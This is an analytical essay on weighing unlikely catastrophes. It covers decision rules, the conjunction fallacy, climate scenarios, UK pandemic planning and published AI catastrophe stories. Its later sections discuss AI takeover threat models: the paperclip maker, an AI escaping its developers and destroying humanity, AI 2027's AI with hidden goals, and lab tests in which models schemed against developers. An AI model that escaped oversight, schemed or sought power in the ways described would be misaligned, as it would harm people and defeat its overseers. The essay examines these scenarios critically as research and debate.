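The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Wallace and colleagues mostly asked how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, and they warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release is a large step. If each of ten models scores three points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, even though scores have risen by 30 points in total.

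Progress since then has made that warning more important. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High risk in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk in cybersecurity. By late 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones, which put them well ahead of o3, the main model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with. The finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 may still be correct, but it doesn't show what people can now do with open models.

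Even the estimate for gpt-oss can go out of date. People who downloaded the model now have better tools for modifying it than the team had in 2025, and nobody can recall their copies the way an army can replace a stolen key. But an attacker today would probably choose a newer model, so gpt-oss adds less to the danger than it did at release.

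## How much weight a merely possible catastrophe should carry

To decide how much to spend on preventing a flood, war or epidemic, a government needs some idea of how likely it is. An engineer who has proved that a cipher withstands the strongest attacker doesn't need to know how likely an attack is, but governments can rarely prove that their defenses would withstand the worst disaster.

A coherent story about a catastrophe can't establish how likely it is. Suppose somebody describes how a fire in one warehouse could leave a city without insulin. If every step fits what we know about warehouses and pharmacies, the story shows that the shortage could happen. But it would be just as coherent whether such fires happened once every ten years or once every million years. To estimate the likelihood, we would need evidence from outside the story, such as how often warehouses burn down and how much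 insulin pharmacies keep.

Refuting the story doesn't show that the city is safe either. A strike, a contaminated batch or a cyberattack could also cut off the insulin. Suppose that there are 20 independent ways for this to happen, each with a 2% chance of occurring in the next decade. The chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The shortage has a one in three chance of happening, even though each particular story of how it would happen is unlikely. An outcome is at least as likely as any one story that leads to it, and it can be much more likely because other stories can lead to it too.

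### Three ways to decide

The standard rule for decisions under risk is to maximise expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. The rule gives very bad outcomes a lot of weight, but it can't be applied without probabilities.

The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected with the example of a New Yorker who can have a tedious, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago. The better job requires a flight that might crash, so maximin favours the tedious one. Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice behind the veil of ignorance, agreed that it is usually a bad rule. He thought it suited situations in which people can't estimate probabilities,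 care little about gaining more than a guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable.

The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because it only rules out one excuse for inaction. Under stronger versions, nobody may do something risky until they have shown it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that these versions forbid every option, including the precaution itself. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people.

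In his books *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposed a principle restricted to potential catastrophes whose probability regulators cannot reliably estimate. Under this principle, special measures can make sense, but regulators must still consider what the measures cost, whether cheaper ones would work, and what new risks they create.

### A precaution that costs 10

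Suppose that a precaution costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 10,000, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The units might be millions of pounds. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 10,000*p*, so the precaution pays when

10,000*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.001.

Its supporters therefore have to show that the catastrophe has more than one chance in a thousand of happening, but not that it is likely. Showing that it is possible is not enough, because if *p* is one in a million, the precaution costs a thousand times what it saves on average.

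Now suppose that the precaution can itself cause a loss of 10,000, with probability *q*. The expected loss with the precaution is then 10 + 10,000*q*, and it pays only when

10,000*p* > 10 + 10,000*q*, or *p* − *q* > 0.001.

If *p* is 0.005 and *q* is zero, the precaution saves 40 on average. If *q* is 0.0045, it loses 5 on average, even though the original danger is the same. Describing only the catastrophe that a precaution would prevent leaves out half of the calculation. Schneier made this objection to worst-case thinking, and Shue made it to the ticking-bomb hypothetical.

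Maximin copes badly with this change.

| Choice | Worst outcome if the precaution is harmless | Worst outcome if it can cause the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Lose 10,000 | Lose 10,000 |
| Take the precaution | Lose 10 | Lose 10,010 |

If the precaution is harmless, maximin favours it even when *p*, the chance of catastrophe without it, is one in a trillion. If both choices can end in catastrophe, maximin favours doing nothing because its worst case is better by 10, the cost of the precaution. It does so even when *p* is 50% and *q*, the chance of catastrophe with the precaution, is one in a million. If that catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, the extra 10 makes no difference, so the two choices tie and maximin gives no guidance.

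Expected value may understate how bad a ruinous loss is, which is why people sensibly insure their houses even though insurers make a profit. If the loss of 10,000 should count ten times as much, the threshold falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. But *p* − *q* still has to exceed the new threshold, because the loss on the other side has become worse too.

The probabilities may also be very uncertain. If experts can say only that *p* is between 0.0001 and 0.01, expected value gives no clear answer, but Sunstein's principle would favour a harmless precaution that costs 10. If *q* could be anywhere in the same range, his principle no longer favours either side. Evidence about which probability is larger would help, and people can sometimes get it without measuring either one exactly.

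### One per cent and one in ten quadrillion

In November 2001, American officials were worried about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

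Cheney was right to take a 1% chance of nuclear terrorism seriously, since that is ten times the break-even probability in the example above. But a 1% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, which justifies spending up to 100 on a harmless precaution. Treating the loss as certain would justify spending up to 10,000. A government that treated 50 such threats this way would be willing to spend up to 500,000 to avoid an expected loss of 5,000.

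The doctrine also fails when either choice could lead to catastrophe. If a 1% chance that an enemy has a terrible weapon counts as a certainty, then so should a 1% chance that attacking him will start a disastrous war. Suskind thought Cheney's reasoning helped bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they were looking for, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. A bad result doesn't prove a decision was wrong at the time, but the risk of many civilian deaths was foreseeable and belonged in the calculation.

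Pascal's mugging, a puzzle Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, tests expected-value reasoning. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was lower, the mugger could have offset this by promising more days.

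Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what it is. Some think there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be. Others would ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold, although many separate risks that small could add up to a large one.

The mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet, but another magician might reward people who keep theirs. Pascal has no evidence that this is less likely than the mugger's story, and it is hard to see how he could get any. This doesn't fully solve the puzzle, because the two possibilities cancel out only if they are equally likely, and with rewards this large even a tiny difference would matter. But it explains why, in practice, a sensible person can decline to act on a probability that nobody can estimate.

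It is unfair to call Cheney's argument a Pascal's mugging, a label people sometimes apply to any argument about an unlikely disaster. A 1% probability is 100 trillion times as large as the one in Pascal's story, and insurers and engineers deal with 1% risks every day.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

If a decision depends on whether *p* is above or below one in a thousand, errors in judging small probabilities can change the decision. One such error is judging a story more likely because it has more detail, which people often do and psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail can't make a story more likely, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all.

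For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students in April 1982 about possible events in 1983. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. In July 1982, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

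| Event in 1983 | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 (students) | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake) |
| US and Soviet Union break off relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise sharply) |

Forecasters asked about an invasion together with a break in relations gave that combination more than three times the probability that a separate group gave the break alone. Because each group answered only one question, no forecaster contradicted himself. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked, in which case the estimate for the break alone was too low. A scenario can therefore correct an underestimate as well as produce an overestimate.

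Other experiments rule out this defence, because the same people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man, the figure dropped to 29%. The mistake seems to come largely from the link between age and heart attacks, and a good story has many links of this kind.

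People are less likely to rate a detailed story as more probable than its bare outcome when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When students estimated what percentage of a group of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. A minister who hears a frightening scenario could ask her adviser in how many of the next 1,000 years he would expect it to happen. But this works best when the story and the bare outcome are side by side. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warns that correcting yourself in a direct comparison does not fix the problem in general. In politics, people usually hear the story without the bare outcome to compare it with.

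Detail can also raise what people will pay for insurance. In 1993, Eric Johnson and colleagues reported that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism, but only $12.03 for insurance that covered death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. But in 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. They told students about a fictitious disease. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed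 liver, thought they were less likely to. Asking officials to imagine a slow or technical disaster could therefore make it seem less likely to them if they find it hard to picture.

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. He relies partly on experiments that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. Students said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability.

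That conclusion is less secure than the conjunction fallacy, which many researchers have reproduced. In another of the 2001 experiments, most of the 40 students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, but preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money. When the Many Labs 2 project repeated the experiment with thousands of people in 2018, it found a very small difference in the opposite direction. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov also offered another explanation for the shock experiment in 2010, arguing that people can easily work out 1% of $20 but have no such method for 1% of a shock, or of anything else that isn't money.

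### How an extreme climate scenario became a forecast

Nobody can predict the world's emissions for the rest of the century, so climate scientists run their models on a few contrasting scenarios. In RCP8.5, the highest of the four that came into use around 2011, human activity traps an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) explains that the scenario's developers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, but did not say how likely it was.

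Hundreds of papers called the climate scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". Keywan Riahi and colleagues had described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it was at the high end of the possible futures without climate policy. Riahi later wished he had been clearer. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four scenarios in its set that included no climate policy, so it was an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to show what would happen without one. The papers treated an extreme case as a forecast, though nobody had produced evidence that it was likely.

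Experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario. Hausfather mentions a survey of energy experts who gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a planner would make very different decisions depending on which one they relied on.

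RCP8.5 was useful even if it was unlikely. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, so researchers could use the scenario to find out which changes the warming causes. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues also defended it for practical planning in 2020, arguing that it was the closest match to past emissions and to those expected by 2050, according to the Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm worked. It could still be a poor forecast for 2100, since the scenarios differ most in the second half of the century.

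In April 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios replaced them. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cite climate policies, recent emissions and cheaper renewable energy. Their new "High" scenario assumes that governments abandon existing policies. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) estimates that it would cause about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

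President Donald Trump said the UN's climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster reply that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, but that there has also been real progress. The new "Medium" scenario, which extends current policies, leads to about 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5. They attribute only about 0.7°C of this to technology and policy, because the average of the older scenarios without climate policy was already about 1°C below RCP8.5. Anyone who credits climate policy with the whole 1.7°C is treating the worst case as the forecast, as did the papers that called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

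The new scenarios still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues require each one to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that this is a subjective judgement. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that without a formal assessment of plausibility nobody can tell why one scenario is the highest plausible one. This criticism is fair, because an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs at least a rough probability. The designers answer that any probabilities would depend on choices that researchers don't agree about, but they expect the extreme scenarios to be less likely than the middle ones.

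Extreme warming remains possible even if we set aside the most extreme emissions scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly than scientists expect. In Hausfather's 2026 calculations, warming has a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 even under the Medium scenario.

### The UK's reasonable worst case

British officials plan for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of a risk that they consider plausible enough to prepare for. In the government's 2017 risk register, the scenario for pandemic influenza was that up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. The scenario for a new infectious disease was that several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

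"The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic," Heather Hallett concluded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024). According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), an association of health service trusts, the flaws her inquiry found included relying too much on the influenza scenario and planning to deal with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread.

The influenza scenario was not a good test of every defence, despite its high death toll. A system that is secure against Kerckhoffs's enemy is also secure against weaker ones, but preparations for influenza don't necessarily work against other diseases. A hospital that has planned for a terrible flu season may have plenty of beds and antiviral drugs, but it still can't trace the contacts of people with a new coronavirus.

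Officials also left out the harm that their own response could do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes a government board which admitted in 2022 that the assessments still did not fully assess the risks of measures such as lockdowns. The board noted that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. This harm corresponds to the loss that the precaution causes in the earlier example. The inquiry also recognised that responding too slowly to a very dangerous disease could make society and the economy collapse. It recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases, assess a wider range of scenarios, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one.

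Knowing the worst case did not make ministers act quickly either. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report*, all four governments in the UK knew that up to 80% of the population might be infected, yet February 2020 was "a lost month". One possible reason is that officials call a scenario a "worst case" whether its chance is 1% or 50%, so the label doesn't change as the scenario becomes more likely. British ministers may have mistaken something close to a forecast for an extreme case, while readers of climate papers made the opposite mistake. Attaching a probability to the scenario and revising it as the evidence changed would have helped in both situations.

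### Writing the story and pricing it separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the probabilities of catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Past losses are a poor guide because most of these catastrophes have never happened. The paper suggests giving the work to two independent groups.

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
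2. Experienced insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all these figures into an estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures, then starts again with a new story.

The idea comes from an exercise the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers must estimate their losses, and they need to know the place and the wind to work out which clients would be affected. But the Treasury asks mainly about the size of the losses, so the exercise is little evidence that underwriters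 can judge the probability of something that has never happened.

Suppose underwriters expect such an attack once in 500 years, with a loss of $5 billion each time. These figures are invented, but they give an expected loss of $10 million a year. An analyst who studies only past attacks might notice a fifth of this risk, and her estimate would then be $8 million a year too low. *Dark Speculation* extends this calculation to many risks with a mathematical model, in which the shortfall grows with each risk she misses.

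However, the model measures her error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true figure. If the true figure is $1 million a year, her $2 million is much closer than their $10 million. Carpenter and colleagues accept that frightened narrators and underwriters could together push the estimate high enough for a regulator to ban something harmless. They expect separating the two roles to help, because underwriters can be sceptical about a story they did not write. That is plausible, but they assume without testing that the underwriters will be calmer.

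The forecasters in Istanbul are a reason for doubt, because added detail raised their estimates even though they were independent of the people who wrote the scenarios and most were professionals. One remedy would be to show some underwriters the full story and others only its outcome. If the first group gave the higher probability, either the detail had misled that group or the other had overlooked a cause, and the agency could ask both to reconsider. The agency would also have to make sure its stories did not overlap, or it would count the same catastrophe twice.

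A story can be useful even if the underwriters get its probability wrong. In another example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. Each step is an opportunity to stop him. The AI company could report the request, and the police could watch the laboratories. But terrorists may also learn something from a published story, and Carpenter and colleagues think some stories should stay private, partly because an AI system with harmful aims could learn from them which of its actions people are ready to detect.

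The underwriters also warn regulators not to adopt the most restrictive policy just because someone has imagined the end of the world. Their estimates cover only the harm AI might do, not its benefits or the harm restrictions might do. A narrator could also describe how a ban on some AI system delays the treatment for a new disease, and the underwriters could estimate how likely that delay is and how much harm it would do.

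## Imagined AI catastrophes as policy arguments

The best-known stories about AI catastrophes resemble one another but are used to prove different things. Bostrom's paperclip maker is about what is possible, while his story about home-made nuclear weapons is about what governments would have to do *if* a certain kind of technology existed. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a takeover story to illustrate an outcome they consider almost inevitable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast with dates.

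| Case | What its authors use it to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | A very intelligent system need not have good goals | A reason why intelligence must bring good goals |
| Easy nuclear weapons | If almost anyone could destroy a city, only intensive surveillance would prevent disaster | Another way to prevent it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, by one route or another | A reason to expect harmless goals, or a chance to correct mistakes |
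| *AI 2027* | Superhuman AI may well arrive around 2027 | Events that fall behind the dates or take another course |

The complaint that a story is far-fetched is serious for a forecast but barely touches the paperclip maker, which only has to be coherent.

### Would a superintelligence have good goals?

Many people assume that a superintelligence would be wise enough to want good things. Bostrom's answer does not really need the paperclips.

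1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at finding ways to achieve goals.
2. A system can have that skill whatever its goals are.
3. So a very intelligent system need not have good goals.

Nick Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making AI rests on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers would reply that anyone who understood the world well enough would see that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and so would not do it. But a con artist may understand his victim's feelings perfectly and use that understanding to rob her. A philosopher who thinks that knowing what is right always motivates one to do it could refuse to call the paperclip maker intelligent, but that would not make it less dangerous.

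The argument leaves out how people build AI. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for answers that people like, rather than picking goals at random. Bostrom's story can't show how often this training goes wrong, because he stipulated the failure.

Strange goals also do not make a system dangerous by themselves. To connect such goals to danger, Bostrom relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for nearly any goal. Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that this claim does not establish *how much* power a system would seek. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always try to get more. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals, the best plan is to seek power even if this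 destroys humanity.

The paperclip maker satisfies that premise because Bostrom gave it a goal for which more steel is always useful. He has argued that a limited goal might not remove the danger. A machine built to make exactly one million paperclips could never fully rule out a counting error, and might use any amount of resources to check again. This is also possible, but it assumes the machine would keep using resources to gain the last trillionth of a percentage point of certainty.

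### A world with easy nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Nobody knew that in advance, and Bostrom considers us lucky that it turned out this way.

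Bostrom argues that some people would use such a weapon, that ordinary policing could not stop them all, and that civilisation would therefore survive only if governments became far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Invented numbers illustrate why he thinks the surveillance would have to be so intensive. If one person in a million would set off a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 bombers. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, and would have to stop about 99.99% to expect no more than one explosion.

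People who can watch everybody may also be able to rule everybody permanently, so this precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that. His conclusion is conditional, and he does not claim that anyone should hand out the tags now. This is a fair reply, but a government can't learn from the story how likely such an invention is or whether there would be time to set up the surveillance after somebody made it.

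The story also leaves out any defence except stopping the bomber, which is reasonable for a nuclear explosion but less reasonable for an AI system that helps people make viruses. Vaccines and better ventilation could protect people from an attacker the police missed. Anyone who uses the nuclear case to argue for surveillance of AI users has to show that such defences would fail.

### A takeover by any route

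Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it and eventually destroys humanity. They do not expect events to happen this way. They argue that a person playing chess against a top computer program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict losing. Their argument has roughly four premises.

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and nobody can choose the goals that result.
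2. A superintelligence with goals like these would do better by its own standards without us.
3. It would be able to get rid of us.
4. We would have no second chance if we got it wrong.

They are right that the details matter little once we accept the premises. As with the insulin shortage, many unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome. If a hostile superintelligence had 20 independent ways to defeat us, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 99%.

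But every route depends on the system having dangerous goals. If the chance of that is 10%, the overall risk is about 9.9%, and another hundred routes could not raise it above 10%. Showing that Sable's plan would fail at some point therefore changes the estimate very little, and so does inventing another plan. The dispute is mainly about what goals training produces and whether people could correct mistakes in time.

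Critics of the book, among them the philosopher William MacAskill, focus on the second of these. They argue that if AI improves gradually, researchers can study the faults of weaker systems and fix them before anyone builds one that could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some system must still be the first with that ability, and that researchers can't safely test whether their methods work on it. This answer is strongest if the dangerous system differs greatly from earlier ones. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the earlier ones are good evidence about it, though perhaps not good enough to justify risking everyone's life.

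### What would have to go right

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, asks how humanity would survive AI, whereas most people who hear these stories ask how AI could destroy humanity. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises, and the paper identifies four main ways to do so.

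| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI | AI has improved quickly and may help to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans it | Each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Its goals do not lead it to destroy us | It competes with us for resources and control |
| Oversight | We reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure add up |

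Even a small yearly risk of oversight failing can add up over long periods. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a dangerous system got past its overseers, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail, so they multiply the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that a ban fails *given that*, and so on. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets

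0.5⁴ = 0.0625,

or about 6%. With 10% for each layer the risk is about 66%, and with 90% it is one in 10,000. To get below 1%, one has to give each layer a chance of at least 68%.

These figures are easy to misuse. They cover a few thousand years, so they are weak evidence about the next ten. "Destroyed" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The probabilities are also conditional, which makes them hard to judge. If a ban has failed because companies were racing each other, the same race may have left them less time for alignment and oversight.

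In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomes a method that assumes destruction and asks what might save us, whereas debates usually assume survival and ask what might go wrong. She thinks the method leads to better-justified probabilities. It does at least expose people who have dismissed the danger without deciding which survival story they believe. But shifting the burden of proof adds no evidence about the danger itself. Anyone whose estimates are consistent should reach the same probability from either starting assumption, and someone who gets 20% from one and 1% from the other has learned only that at least one of her estimates is wrong.

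Leonard Dung, another commentator, points out that the list may be incomplete. For example, several superintelligent systems might restrain one another, with friendly ones protecting us from hostile ones. If that gave us a further 50% chance of survival, the 6% would fall to about 3%. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper limit on the risk, and suggests combining it with estimates of particular routes to disaster, which give a lower limit. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to a host's list of reasons why a friend might skip a party, where it would be possible but surprising for the friend to stay away for some other reason.

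Svarc criticizes Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about alignment. He notes that countries have conflicting goals and pursue power, yet we do not conclude that they will destroy humanity unless somebody describes a mechanism, such as nuclear war. He also finds the evidence of failed alignment weak. In one case they cite, a model asked the user a needless question before doing a sum. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, and that humanity could not deter something vastly more powerful. They also cite newer laboratory tests in which models schemed against their developers. Svarc overestimates how likely failure must be for their argument to work. They never claimed that alignment would almost certainly fail, and even a modest chance of failure raises the total.

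In another hypothetical from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Their most uncomfortable suggestion, drawn from this story, is that safety campaigners should prepare to turn an accident into a ban, though they do not want anyone to cause or permit one. The story depends on the stipulation that losing the city would have led to a lasting ban, which their own examples make doubtful. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor the machines that pollute.

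Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment caused by AI could have the same effect as an accident. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protests against machines have usually only delayed their adoption. They cite one success, an old New Jersey law that protected attendants' jobs and still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol.

Vredenburgh also worries about dangers that build up slowly, because the risk from any single year of AI development may be too small to trigger the precautionary principle. Cappelen and colleagues respond that each year makes it harder to stop later, and that a government should count this as part of the year's risk. This is right in theory, but to apply it officials would need to know how much risk each year adds, and nobody has measured that.

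### Are the probabilities any use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe should not influence policy at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but humanity has never gone extinct. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events that happen at most once.

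In one tournament, experienced forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Whether their disagreement matters depends on the policy. If the loss is 10,000, as in the earlier example, a harmless precaution that costs 10 is worth taking when the risk exceeds 0.1%, so both groups should support it. If the precaution costs 100, the risk has to exceed 1%, so only the specialists should support it.

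Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, such as protecting hospitals from hackers. This advice is good but incomplete. A government that declines to pause AI development because estimates of the risk are unreliable is still betting that the risk is low, even if it never states a probability.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many papers describe AI as a rival to humans or expect it to become conscious, usually without much argument. Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues also think that calculated probabilities look more objective than they are and make whoever produces them look like an expert on the future.

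The criticism about consciousness does not affect Bostrom's argument, because a paperclip maker needs no feelings. The point about material conditions weakens the academic papers more than the stories politicians have read. *AI 2027*, which was not among the papers, includes chip supplies, company revenues and Chinese industrial policy. The search for papers ended in September 2024. One of the few papers that Bareis and colleagues praise, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that existing evidence did not support accelerating growth in AI's abilities, but researchers have since measured that growth.

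### AI 2027 and its record

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI can replace its best programmers by early 2027. The company uses the AI to speed up AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. OpenBrain can't tell whether its systems have the intended goals, and a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one ending, the company keeps going and the AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

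Critics can challenge the AI 2027 scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If four steps such as automated coding, rapid acceleration, hidden bad goals and a refusal to stop each had a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%, even without requiring them to happen by particular dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues could accept this. They describe the scenario as one of many possible futures, and they later clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year for AI that matches humans generally, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario's dates also give critics something to check, unlike the paperclip maker thought experiment, which has no dates.

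In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the forecasters compared the scenario's first year with actual events. The paper is from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit organisation that produced the scenario.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
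| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the amount predicted. Other forecasters, in a survey, also expected too high a score, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the true figure was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

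Overall, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario covers 33 months up to the end of 2027, and at that pace the same events would take

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which would put superintelligence in the middle of 2029. By then Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved to 2029 and that of his colleague Eli Lifland to the early 2030s.

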